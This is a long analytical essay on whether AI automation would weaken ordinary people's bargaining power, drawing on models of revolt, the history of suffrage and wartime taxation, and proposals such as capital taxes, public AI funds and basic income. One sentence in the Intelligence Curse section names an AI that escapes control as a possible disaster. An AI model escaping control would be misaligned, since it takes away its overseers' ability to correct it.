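| Autonomous weapons protect the elite | 25% | 30 | 40 | 25 | No concessions, and a revolt |
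| Revolt is almost hopeless | 10% | 30 | 40 | 0 | No concessions and no revolt |

In the fourth row, the public still expects to gain 5 by revolting, but the elite would rather take the risk than give up 30. In the last row, the public would expect to lose 4, so nobody revolts and the elite does not need to pay for repression.

In this model, people's work protects them only by making repression more expensive. Automating their jobs could be enough to make the elite choose repression, but so could cheap surveillance, even if everyone still had a job.

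### Would AI make revolt harder?

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that AI surveillance and automated forces would protect governments from revolt. But he cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades. That would partly support Goldstein and Salib's hope that ordinary people will have more powerful weapons too, though terrorists could also get them.

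AI could also make it harder for people to act together. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, points out that people in a crowded square can see that others are angry too, and know that the others can see it. People who each follow a personalised news feed may have the same grievance without realising how many others share it. In Ova's model, when private information replaces public information, people revolt only in extreme conditions. But social media can also help protesters organise, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

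In Ova's model, the danger to an elite also passes, because people are most willing to revolt soon after a sharp fall in their living standards and get used to being poorer after roughly four to nine years. If this is right, a government that survived the first decade of mass unemployment might have little to fear afterwards. But the four-to-nine-year estimate comes from research on how quickly people's happiness adapts, which may not be a good guide to how long they stay angry with their government.

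### Did fear of revolution extend the vote?

British politicians sometimes said openly that they were extending the vote to avoid revolution. When Earl Grey introduced the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The act still left the great majority of people without a vote. Parliament saw no need for further reform in the 1850s, when there was less unrest. After an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, it passed the Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

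The share of ten-year-olds in school then rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson give similar accounts of France, Germany and Sweden, but they concede that the evidence from the United States is more mixed.

A pattern found in four countries could reflect which countries were chosen, so Aidt and Jensen looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because the threat of a revolution that never happened is hard to measure, they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, on the theory that news from abroad makes both rulers and the public think a revolution at home is more likely.

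In a sample of 12 Western European countries, an additional major revolution elsewhere in Europe increased the share of men who could vote by nearly two percentage points in the short run and raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%. In 1848, for example, revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February. By the end of March, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Belgium had all announced concessions.

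The main difficulty is that many of the revolutions happened in a few years, such as 1830, 1848 and 1917–18. Another change across Europe at those times, perhaps the spread of liberal ideas, might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen still found an effect after allowing for anything that affected all the countries equally in a given year, though the estimate was less precise. Revolutions also had more effect on nearby countries than on distant ones, as one would expect if fear caused the reforms. The number of prominent liberal writers in a country made no significant difference.

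Fear of revolution was probably an important cause of democracy in Europe, though not the only one. Von Knebel doubts that it was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how likely people are to revolt, and Aidt and Jensen's evidence is more direct.

Another of their findings is less encouraging for a future with AI. In the countries with data on income inequality, elites were less willing to extend the vote in response to a threat when inequality was high, presumably because they had more to lose.

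### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Von Knebel finds it more plausible that rulers extended the vote because they needed large, willing armies. Many countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Aidt and Jensen's results give this some support. Being at war increased the share of men with the vote by three or four percentage points but did not reliably predict when reforms would happen.

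There is better evidence that the need for soldiers led to higher taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage collected top income tax rates in 20 countries back to 1800 and found that fighting a war with a mass army was associated with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. Their earlier study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), found a similar pattern for inheritance taxes.

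Taxes rose sharply during the First World War. In Britain, someone with an income of £10,000 paid 8% of it in tax in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918, while someone with £100 went from 5.4% to 9.9%. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and proposed an income tax in July. According to Michigan Radio, the top rate was 21.9% in 1917 and 72.5% by 1920.

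Scheve and Stasavage think voters saw these taxes as compensation. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it seemed fair to make rich men give up some of their money. Canadian politicians called this the "conscription of wealth". The countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that governments at war taxed the rich because they needed money and the rich had it.

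*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) tested the fairness explanation using the home addresses of more than 839,000 British soldiers who died in the First World War. For each additional percentage point in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts, left-wing parties won about 0.47 percentage points more of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the difference was larger among Conservatives. The national debt was the same for every constituency, so it cannot easily explain these differences. Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money probably mattered too, and also cites a German study in which places with more war dead gave more support to the extreme right, so sacrifice does not always lead to demands for redistribution.

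These findings cast doubt on the expectation that voters would tax the owners of AI. Goldstein and Salib argue that a majority could vote to share out the gains, but in Scheve and Stasavage's data, universal male suffrage did not raise top tax rates. Voters did get schools, pensions and health insurance, but governments could fund much of this by taxing ordinary people's incomes and spending. If AI did nearly all the work, governments would have to tax the owners of capital instead.

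Voting may still have been necessary to turn wartime sacrifice into higher taxes. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about one point elsewhere. In another, the increases were 16 and 11 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that even then, mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The owners of AI would probably have those resources. Support for high taxes on the rich also weakened as memories of the world wars faded, according to a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book in EuropeNow. Scheve and Stasavage add that precise long-range weapons are making mass armies less useful. Governments may therefore not need to ask the public to fight in mass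 armies again, with or without AI.

### Did strikes win welfare states?

Strikes are the most direct way for people to gain power from their work, but there is little good evidence about what they achieved. Sweden extended the vote in 1909 after strikes and demonstrations. Aidt and Jensen cite a study by Kim of 12 Western European countries from 1880 onwards that linked strikes to suffrage reform. They report that the link does not hold up after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them.

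The effect of strikes on welfare states is also hard to separate from the effects of votes and fear of revolution. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance partly to avoid revolution. Britain introduced health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914, after most working men had gained the vote. Sweden had almost no redistribution until 1920, just after it became fully democratic. Employers in all three countries needed workers throughout this period, so that need alone cannot explain when these policies began.

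### Ideas, rivalry and rising incomes

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider several other explanations, including that elites came to believe that excluding most people was unjust. They think this helps explain why women got the vote, since women's suffrage did not threaten to redistribute much money from rich to poor. It explains less well why poor men got it. Educated people all over Europe had access to Enlightenment ideas by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden became democracies much later than France.

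Politicians might also extend the vote to win elections. In Britain in 1867, the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical reform than the one he had helped to defeat the year before. But the reform increased the electorate by 145% in towns and only 45% in the countryside, where his party was strongest, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control the details. This seems plausible, but it means party competition affected who got the vote and when, even if fear made reform necessary.

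Another common theory is that countries become democratic as they get richer. Richer countries are more likely to be democracies. But in Aidt and Jensen's data, income and education mostly don't explain how far countries had extended the vote, although income does help explain when they introduced reforms.

Von Knebel also considers the theory that industrialists accepted democracy because they needed educated workers. He points out that the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and are spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner would have gained little by supporting it.

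Some countries fit none of the theories about workers well. India gave all adults the vote in 1950, when most Indians worked in farming and could not read. Greece extended the vote in 1844 with hardly any industry, though it had just had an uprising, which fits the theory about revolt. The Soviet Union needed educated workers and millions of soldiers, and it gave its people schools and hospitals but no real elections. A state that needs its people may have good reason to keep them healthy and educated but little reason to let them choose the government.

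### Is democracy a fad?

In his essay "Is Democracy a Fad?", the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until about 200 years ago. Other trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

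He then uses Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to explain why democracy spread when it did. Landowners feared democracy because voters could easily divide up their land. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, so industrialists had less to fear from voters. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because city crowds were harder to ignore and industrial economies easier to disrupt.

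Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. Voters who lived on welfare might also demand much more redistribution, since incomes would be very unequal and taking money from the owners would no longer discourage anyone from working. He describes the present as a period between industrialisation and full automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He gives a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, if people and states still exist then.

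One commenter thought this was too confident. Garfinkel says that trends lasting a couple of centuries often reverse, but he gives no statistics, and he notes that some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer. The commenter suggested staying closer to 50% until somebody has studied how often such trends reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that a database of historical trends would help. His historical comparison is weak evidence, because almost all earlier states were poor and agricultural. His argument about automation is more convincing, but it depends on how well the theory explains democracy.

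### Would competition force governments to neglect people?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts more weight on competition between countries. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them some power, he said, built stronger economies and armies, so other countries had to copy them or fall behind.

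Duvenaud thinks AI could make free citizens a disadvantage. Most people are too busy working to spend all day blocking roads. He expects governments would have to restrict protest or collapse if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do. If everyone lived on a fixed government allowance, people might also have less reason to tolerate one another, because a larger share for one group would mean less for the rest.

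Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people seem to lose power because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this. But a government that feared its unemployed citizens could also give them more money, as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the threat is frequent. It would probably choose repression only if that were cheaper.

Wiblin also asked why people would lose out if they owned the AIs and received all the profits. Duvenaud answered that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he could not conclusively rule out people keeping a small share for ever. He also accepted that people living on an allowance could campaign together for a larger total.

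The pressure from competition depends on how much it costs to support the public. Suppose two countries start equal, and one invests everything it can and grows by 20% a year. If the other spends 1% of its investment money on its people instead, it grows by 19.8%, and after 50 years its rival is only about 9% larger. If it spends 20%, it grows by 16%, and its rival ends up more than five times as large. Competition would therefore leave room for modest support but could make generous support dangerous, at least for a country with hostile neighbours.

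### What keeps democracy in place

Even if elites originally shared power because they needed people, democracy might survive without that need. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model cannot settle this, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the public has it. But 13 of the 22 European countries in Aidt and Jensen's list of reforms restricted or abolished voting rights at least once by 1938.

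Germany, Italy and Austria became dictatorships between the world wars even though their governments needed both workers and soldiers. Since then, most rich democracies have ended conscription or greatly reduced their armies, and their elections have continued. The need for soldiers therefore does not seem essential to keeping an existing democracy. But these countries still needed workers, so their experience does not show what would happen if governments needed neither.

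To end an established democracy, an elite would have to pay for a coup as well as for the repression that followed. In the earlier example, the elite would gain 30 by ending democracy. If repression costs 40, a coup is not worthwhile even if it is free. If AI cuts the cost of repression to 20, a coup is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10. If AI also makes incomes so unequal that democracy costs the elite 60, a coup is worthwhile at any cost below 40. The greater demands for redistribution that Garfinkel describes could therefore matter as much as better surveillance.

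Von Knebel thinks democracies have lasted partly because they perform well. He cites research finding that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20%. Democracies have also tended to win wars, though perhaps because they choose their wars more carefully. They have been better at gathering information and correcting mistakes than centralised states such as the Soviet Union. AI could weaken all these advantages by doing the research, fighting and planning for any government that owned it. But if dictatorships merely caught up, people in democracies would have no obvious reason to switch.

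Democracy is already in some trouble without full automation. Von Knebel cites data in which 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun. Growing richer seems to make a decline less likely to start, but it does not help much afterwards. If AI makes rich democracies richer, the added wealth may protect the healthy ones more than those already in decline.

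Like the evidence from oil states, these theories are more worrying for people who already live under dictatorships than for people in democracies. A dictator with enough surveillance and reliable enough weapons could avoid making concessions without needing a coup. In an established democracy, anyone who wanted to end elections would need the help of soldiers, police, judges and officials, many of whom might refuse. Replacing those people with obedient machines could be more dangerous than automating ordinary jobs, because it would make both a coup and repression easier.

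## Whether the gains could be shared before workers lose bargaining power

If elites share mainly with people they need or fear, people should try to secure a share of the gains from AI while their labour is still needed. In the original bread economy, the owners would lose all 300 of their loaves in a general strike, so they would have good reason to agree if the workers demanded a tenth of whatever future machines produce. Once self-running machines bake 2,800 loaves a year, the owners owe the workers 280 of them but would lose nothing in a strike. They will then keep their promise only if something other than a need for the workers' labour makes them.

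People would therefore need to secure their share early, in a form that is hard to take back. Economists and writers on AI have proposed four main ideas: a global tax on capital, public ownership of AI, a universal basic income, and a combination of stronger democratic institutions and AI tools that keep people productive. These differ in who pays, who could block or undo them, and whether people keep any bargaining power. Some could also harm workers more if introduced early.

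### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide tax on capital, at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They think full automation would remove one standard objection to high taxes, which is that they discourage hard work and new businesses. But automation would strengthen another objection, because when machines build machines, growth depends on how much their owners reinvest, so a tax that reduces saving lowers growth every year.

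Suppose the owners start with capital worth 100, earn 20% a year and reinvest four fifths of what remains after tax, while the public spends all the tax revenue.

| Tax on income from capital | Growth of capital per year | Revenue in the first year | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 2 | 8 | 113 |
| 50% | 8% | 10 | 22 | 101 |

The high tax brings in more revenue than the lower one for about 28 years and less after that. The public could avoid the slowdown in capital growth by reinvesting four fifths of the revenue, because capital would then grow by 16% a year at any tax rate.

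Trammell and Patel consider other taxes. In principle, a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving. But capital would still end up in very few hands, along with the power it brings. Owners could not move land abroad to escape a land tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits the revenue. Large inheritances are a better target. About half of what people leave is money they had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the capital of the living.

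### Would workers pay the tax?

Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as production needs them. If savers require a 5% return after tax and the government takes a third of the income from capital, machines have to earn 7.5% before tax. Fewer machines earn that much, so the capital stock shrinks, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less.

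The size of the effect depends on how savers respond. The table shows an economy that starts with output of 100, a labour share of 60% and an elasticity of substitution of 1. The last column shows the long-run result if savers still require a 5% return.

| | No tax | Tax, owners save as before | Tax, owners save less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 46 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 13 | 10 |
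| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 73 | 56 |

In the last column, workers end up poorer even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that a global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing it. He also thinks the damage grows as machines become better substitutes for workers, because firms then cut back more sharply on machines when their price rises.

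The true effect probably lies between the last two columns. Capital takes years to wear out, and some very rich people would keep saving at a lower return because they cannot spend all they have. But the objection is serious for any government considering heavy taxes on capital in the next few years.

It is much weaker after full automation, since a tax that slowed the growth of compute would not lower wages in Restrepo's formula. The tax seems able to help workers at that point, as long as owners keep enough to go on investing, though Albrecht thinks it would still fail. If machines earned 50% of their value a year and lost 30% to depreciation, the government could take half of the remaining 20%. Owners would still earn 10%, and Albrecht thinks savers need only 3–5%.

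The tax would therefore harm workers most in the years when they have the most power to demand it. Owners would resist it, and a later government could cut the rate. Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, not just the income from it, so that ordinary people keep some economic power.

### Public ownership of AI

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns broadly, but he does not say how a government would acquire it. The most ambitious American proposal is a bill that would give the public half ownership of the country's largest AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced it in June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

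According to Fortune (2026), Sanders's bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. He expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 to each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs. According to Newsday, these companies, and any that later reached the threshold, would hand over shares instead of cash.

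Existing shareholders would pay at first, since they would lose half of what they own. If investors believed this would never happen again, it would not discourage them from investing in future. But under the rule for new companies, founders and investors would expect to lose half of any large success. A start-up with sales of $190 million would have a strong reason to move abroad before it grew further.

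Paying out 5% a year could also shrink the public's stake. 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026) notes that the leading AI companies make little or no profit. If they paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to pay for the cheques, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The cheques could still grow if the companies' value rose quickly.

A public stake would give the public some control, but only through the government. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* treats this concentration of power as a concern. The arrangement also matters for the second step of the argument, because a president who stopped caring about the public could appoint commissioners who felt the same way.

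People would have more bargaining power if they controlled the compute. In the bread economy with 280,000 units of compute, a strike by every worker would reduce output by only 0.4%. If the workers owned half the compute and could switch it off, they could nearly halve output. 凤凰网 reports that Sam Altman used to propose giving people money and now proposes giving them computing power. But if the chips were in somebody else's data centre, the operator could withdraw access, so people would not control them.

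The blogger Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds that Sanders cites. Unlike a technology company, an oil field cannot move to another country. A successful AI company can also lose its lead to a rival within months, so a fund that owned only today's leaders might be worth much less than Sanders expects. Sanders's rule for new companies deals with this problem, but it also discourages them.

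### A universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The United States produces roughly $90,000 per person a year, so the cost as a share of output would be about:

| Payment per person per year | Cost now | Cost if output grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $12,000 | 13% | 1.3% |
| $45,000 | 50% | 5% |

The first row shows the dividend Sanders proposes, and the payment in the last row would roughly replace all the wages Americans now earn. Paying everyone $12,000 would cost about $4 trillion today, compared with nearly $2.8 trillion for Social Security and Medicare together. The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay at least as much in extra tax as they received.

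The last column assumes that payments rise with prices but not with output, and that land and energy do not become much scarcer. If the $12,000 rose with output instead, everyone would receive $120,000 and the cost would stay at 13%. Tying payments to output would be worth far more to the public than any likely change to the starting amount, and the public could best insist on it before output takes off.

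More than 200 pilot programmes in the United States have tested some form of guaranteed income, according to 凤凰网. One that began in March 2026 pays technology and marketing workers who have lost jobs to AI about $1,000 a month for a year, and offers training and help finding work. In a study by OpenResearch, a group that Altman supports, people who received cash spent more on basic needs and on helping others. Such programmes and studies provide evidence about how people use the money, but they cannot show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed.

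For now, a basic income would increase workers' bargaining power, because people with $1,000 a month could hold out longer in a strike or turn down a bad job. Once employers no longer needed workers, that advantage would disappear and people would be left dependent on the government, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The government could also easily cut a payment that came from its annual budget.

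The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, proposes a "universal basic share" of profits instead of a basic income. He thinks lifting people above a minimum income would not protect democracy if the gap between them and the very rich kept growing. A share of profits would rise automatically with output, but people would still depend on the government for it unless they owned the shares themselves.

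### Tools that keep people productive

Drago and Laine would rather delay the loss of bargaining power than compensate people for it. Their plan in The Intelligence Curse has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise.

The first part of the plan in *The Intelligence Curse* is to prevent disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control. The paper warns that governments might respond to a disaster by putting all advanced AI under a few people's control, which would bring on the intelligence curse. It recommends that governments instead pay for defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

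The second is to spread AI widely, in forms that make people more productive. They want developers to put less effort into agents that do a whole job and more into tools that a person directs. They also favour cheap models that anyone can run and adapt. If an AI that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can afford to replace an employee with it, but most individuals cannot afford to use it themselves.

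Cheap AI helps a worker only while the job still needs a person. Once an AI can do the entire job, her pay cannot exceed what the AI costs. If its price then falls from $20,000 to $200, she is worse off as a worker, even if she benefits as a customer.

Drago and Laine admit that this approach will not work for ever. They want to keep people useful for longer, so that voters have time to notice what is happening and more people can acquire a stake in the AI economy. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep labour necessary permanently, but that is not an argument against keeping it necessary for a few more years.

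How much time there is to share the gains before workers lose bargaining power depends on how quickly AI improves. In 2025 Drago and Laine cited a trend suggesting that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, office workers may have little time left. Workers in physical jobs could have more, because robots still lag behind.

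Drago and Laine hope that in the longer run each person will have an AI agent that reflects their judgement and tastes. The agent would earn money for its owner, and the government would tax the owner. But competition from cheap copies of other agents would remove most of these earnings unless the agent had something the copies lacked. Drago and Laine suggest helping people and small businesses keep control of their own data, which might give some of them such an advantage.

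The third part is to strengthen democracy while it still works. Drago and Laine propose campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, so that a government using AI cannot act before anyone can stop it. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. As a fallback, they suggest a public wealth fund and a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs.

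This is the only one of the four ideas meant to preserve the bargaining power people get from their work. Taxpayers would fund some of the research, and companies that profit from replacing workers would have reason to oppose it. No single vote could undo it, but a better AI model could do so by making the workers replaceable.

### Competition between countries

Any country that shares the gains generously may lose investment to one that does not. Trammell and Patel think automation will worsen this problem for taxes on capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she then invests all her profits in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax after about eight years at a return of 5%, but in less than a year at a return of 100%. Companies could also build robot factories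 in places with few people or little education, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

Large countries can currently pressure tax havens. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Havens have been vulnerable to such threats partly because their small populations limit their economies. If machines did all the work, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and perhaps threaten them militarily.

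Public ownership has a similar weakness, since founders could start their next company abroad. Basu warns that a country that adopted his basic share alone could suffer devastating capital flight. A generous basic income could leave a country with less to invest than its rivals, and a country that kept people involved in production could fall behind one that automated everything.

The Intelligence Curse uses an example from early warfare to explain how technology changes which societies survive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, so power spread to more people. Drago and Laine worry that AI will concentrate power as bronze did, and that countries will have to adopt whatever arrangement makes them strongest, even if their people are worse off.

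International agreement would help with all four ideas, but Drago and Laine doubt that it will come in time. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. Acting soon may also help, because the AI industry is still concentrated in a few countries, and fewer governments would have to agree now than after robot factories had spread around the world. But those governments include the United States and China, which are rivals.

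### What politicians and companies had done by late 2026

Economists across the political spectrum have called for preparation, though not for any particular plan. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a short statement released on 13 July, says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right.

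The statement calls on economists, politicians and technology leaders to study the effects of AI and build suitable institutions. As Fortune pointed out, it does not claim to provide the answers. The signatures are good evidence that many economists take the possibility of rapid change seriously, but not that they agree on how to share the gains.

Parliaments have paid very little attention to sharing the gains from AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work and to classify what the speakers wanted to do. The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's in 97.8% of test cases.

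Only 5,317 speeches dealt with AI and work, or about one in 285. The responses that speakers proposed divided as follows:

| Response | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Encouraging and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Compensation here includes unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg count robot taxes as regulation, so the figure slightly understates interest in redistribution. Most support for compensation came from the left. Like mainstream conservatives, radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

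Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may so far have lost out to AI to form a political force. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the gains shared early, because people may demand a share only after AI has replaced them, when they have less power to insist on it.

The debate changed after the study's last month, at least in the United States. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of survey respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. In June, President Trump also backed government stakes in technology companies. However, Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" when Sanders described his plan to him.

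AI companies have made smaller offers. In October Anthropic said that, if its shareholders agreed, it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund whose priorities would include disruption to the labour market. The stake would be worth about $75 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion in Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'*. If the fund spent 5% of that each year, it would spend about $11 a year per American. The public would get money from the pledge but no bargaining power, because the company would own the fund.

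The day after the November midterm elections, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing. In *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, Jolyen also quotes a critic at the AI Now Institute who thinks the plan does too little to stop technology companies from keeping most of the gains. Employee ownership would help people who work at successful companies but not people without jobs.

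The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, which may improve the chances of redistribution. But the AI industry spent about $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to a memo quoted by Common Dreams. Only seven of the 95 advertisements the New York Times reviewed mentioned AI. Companies with far larger fortunes at stake could spend much more in 2028.

### The case for waiting

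Some economists think early intervention would do more harm than good. Albrecht worries that ideas designed for an economy without workers will shape policy while the economy still depends on workers. Until labour's share of income is close to zero, he says, governments can tax wages, subsidise low-paid work and invest in education. Cameron also sees no need for a new kind of policy just because the technology is new.

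Acting too early could be costly. If a heavy tax on capital cut annual growth from 3% to 2%, output would be about 9% lower after ten years. If labour then kept its value, as Noah Smith thinks it might, workers would have given up that income for protection they did not need.

Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, gives the opposite warning, that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He points out that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. A government that waited could still correct its mistake if elections continued to work, but it might no longer want to if the second step of the argument is right.

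Governments could reduce the conflict by passing a law now that takes effect later. For example, the law could give every citizen an equal stake in a public fund and tax capital heavily only if labour's share of income fell below 40%. Such a law would hurt wages less today, though investors who expected the tax would still invest somewhat less. Drago and Laine similarly want governments to prepare ways of distributing AI's benefits, even if they never need them.

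The law's main weakness is that a legislature could repeal it as labour's share approached 40%, when workers would already have lost some bargaining power. Paying a small dividend from the start would give every voter a reason to defend the law. A company or government that wanted to delay the tax could also dispute the statistics, since American measures of labour's share already differ by about six percentage points. The law would therefore need to specify one measure and who calculates it.
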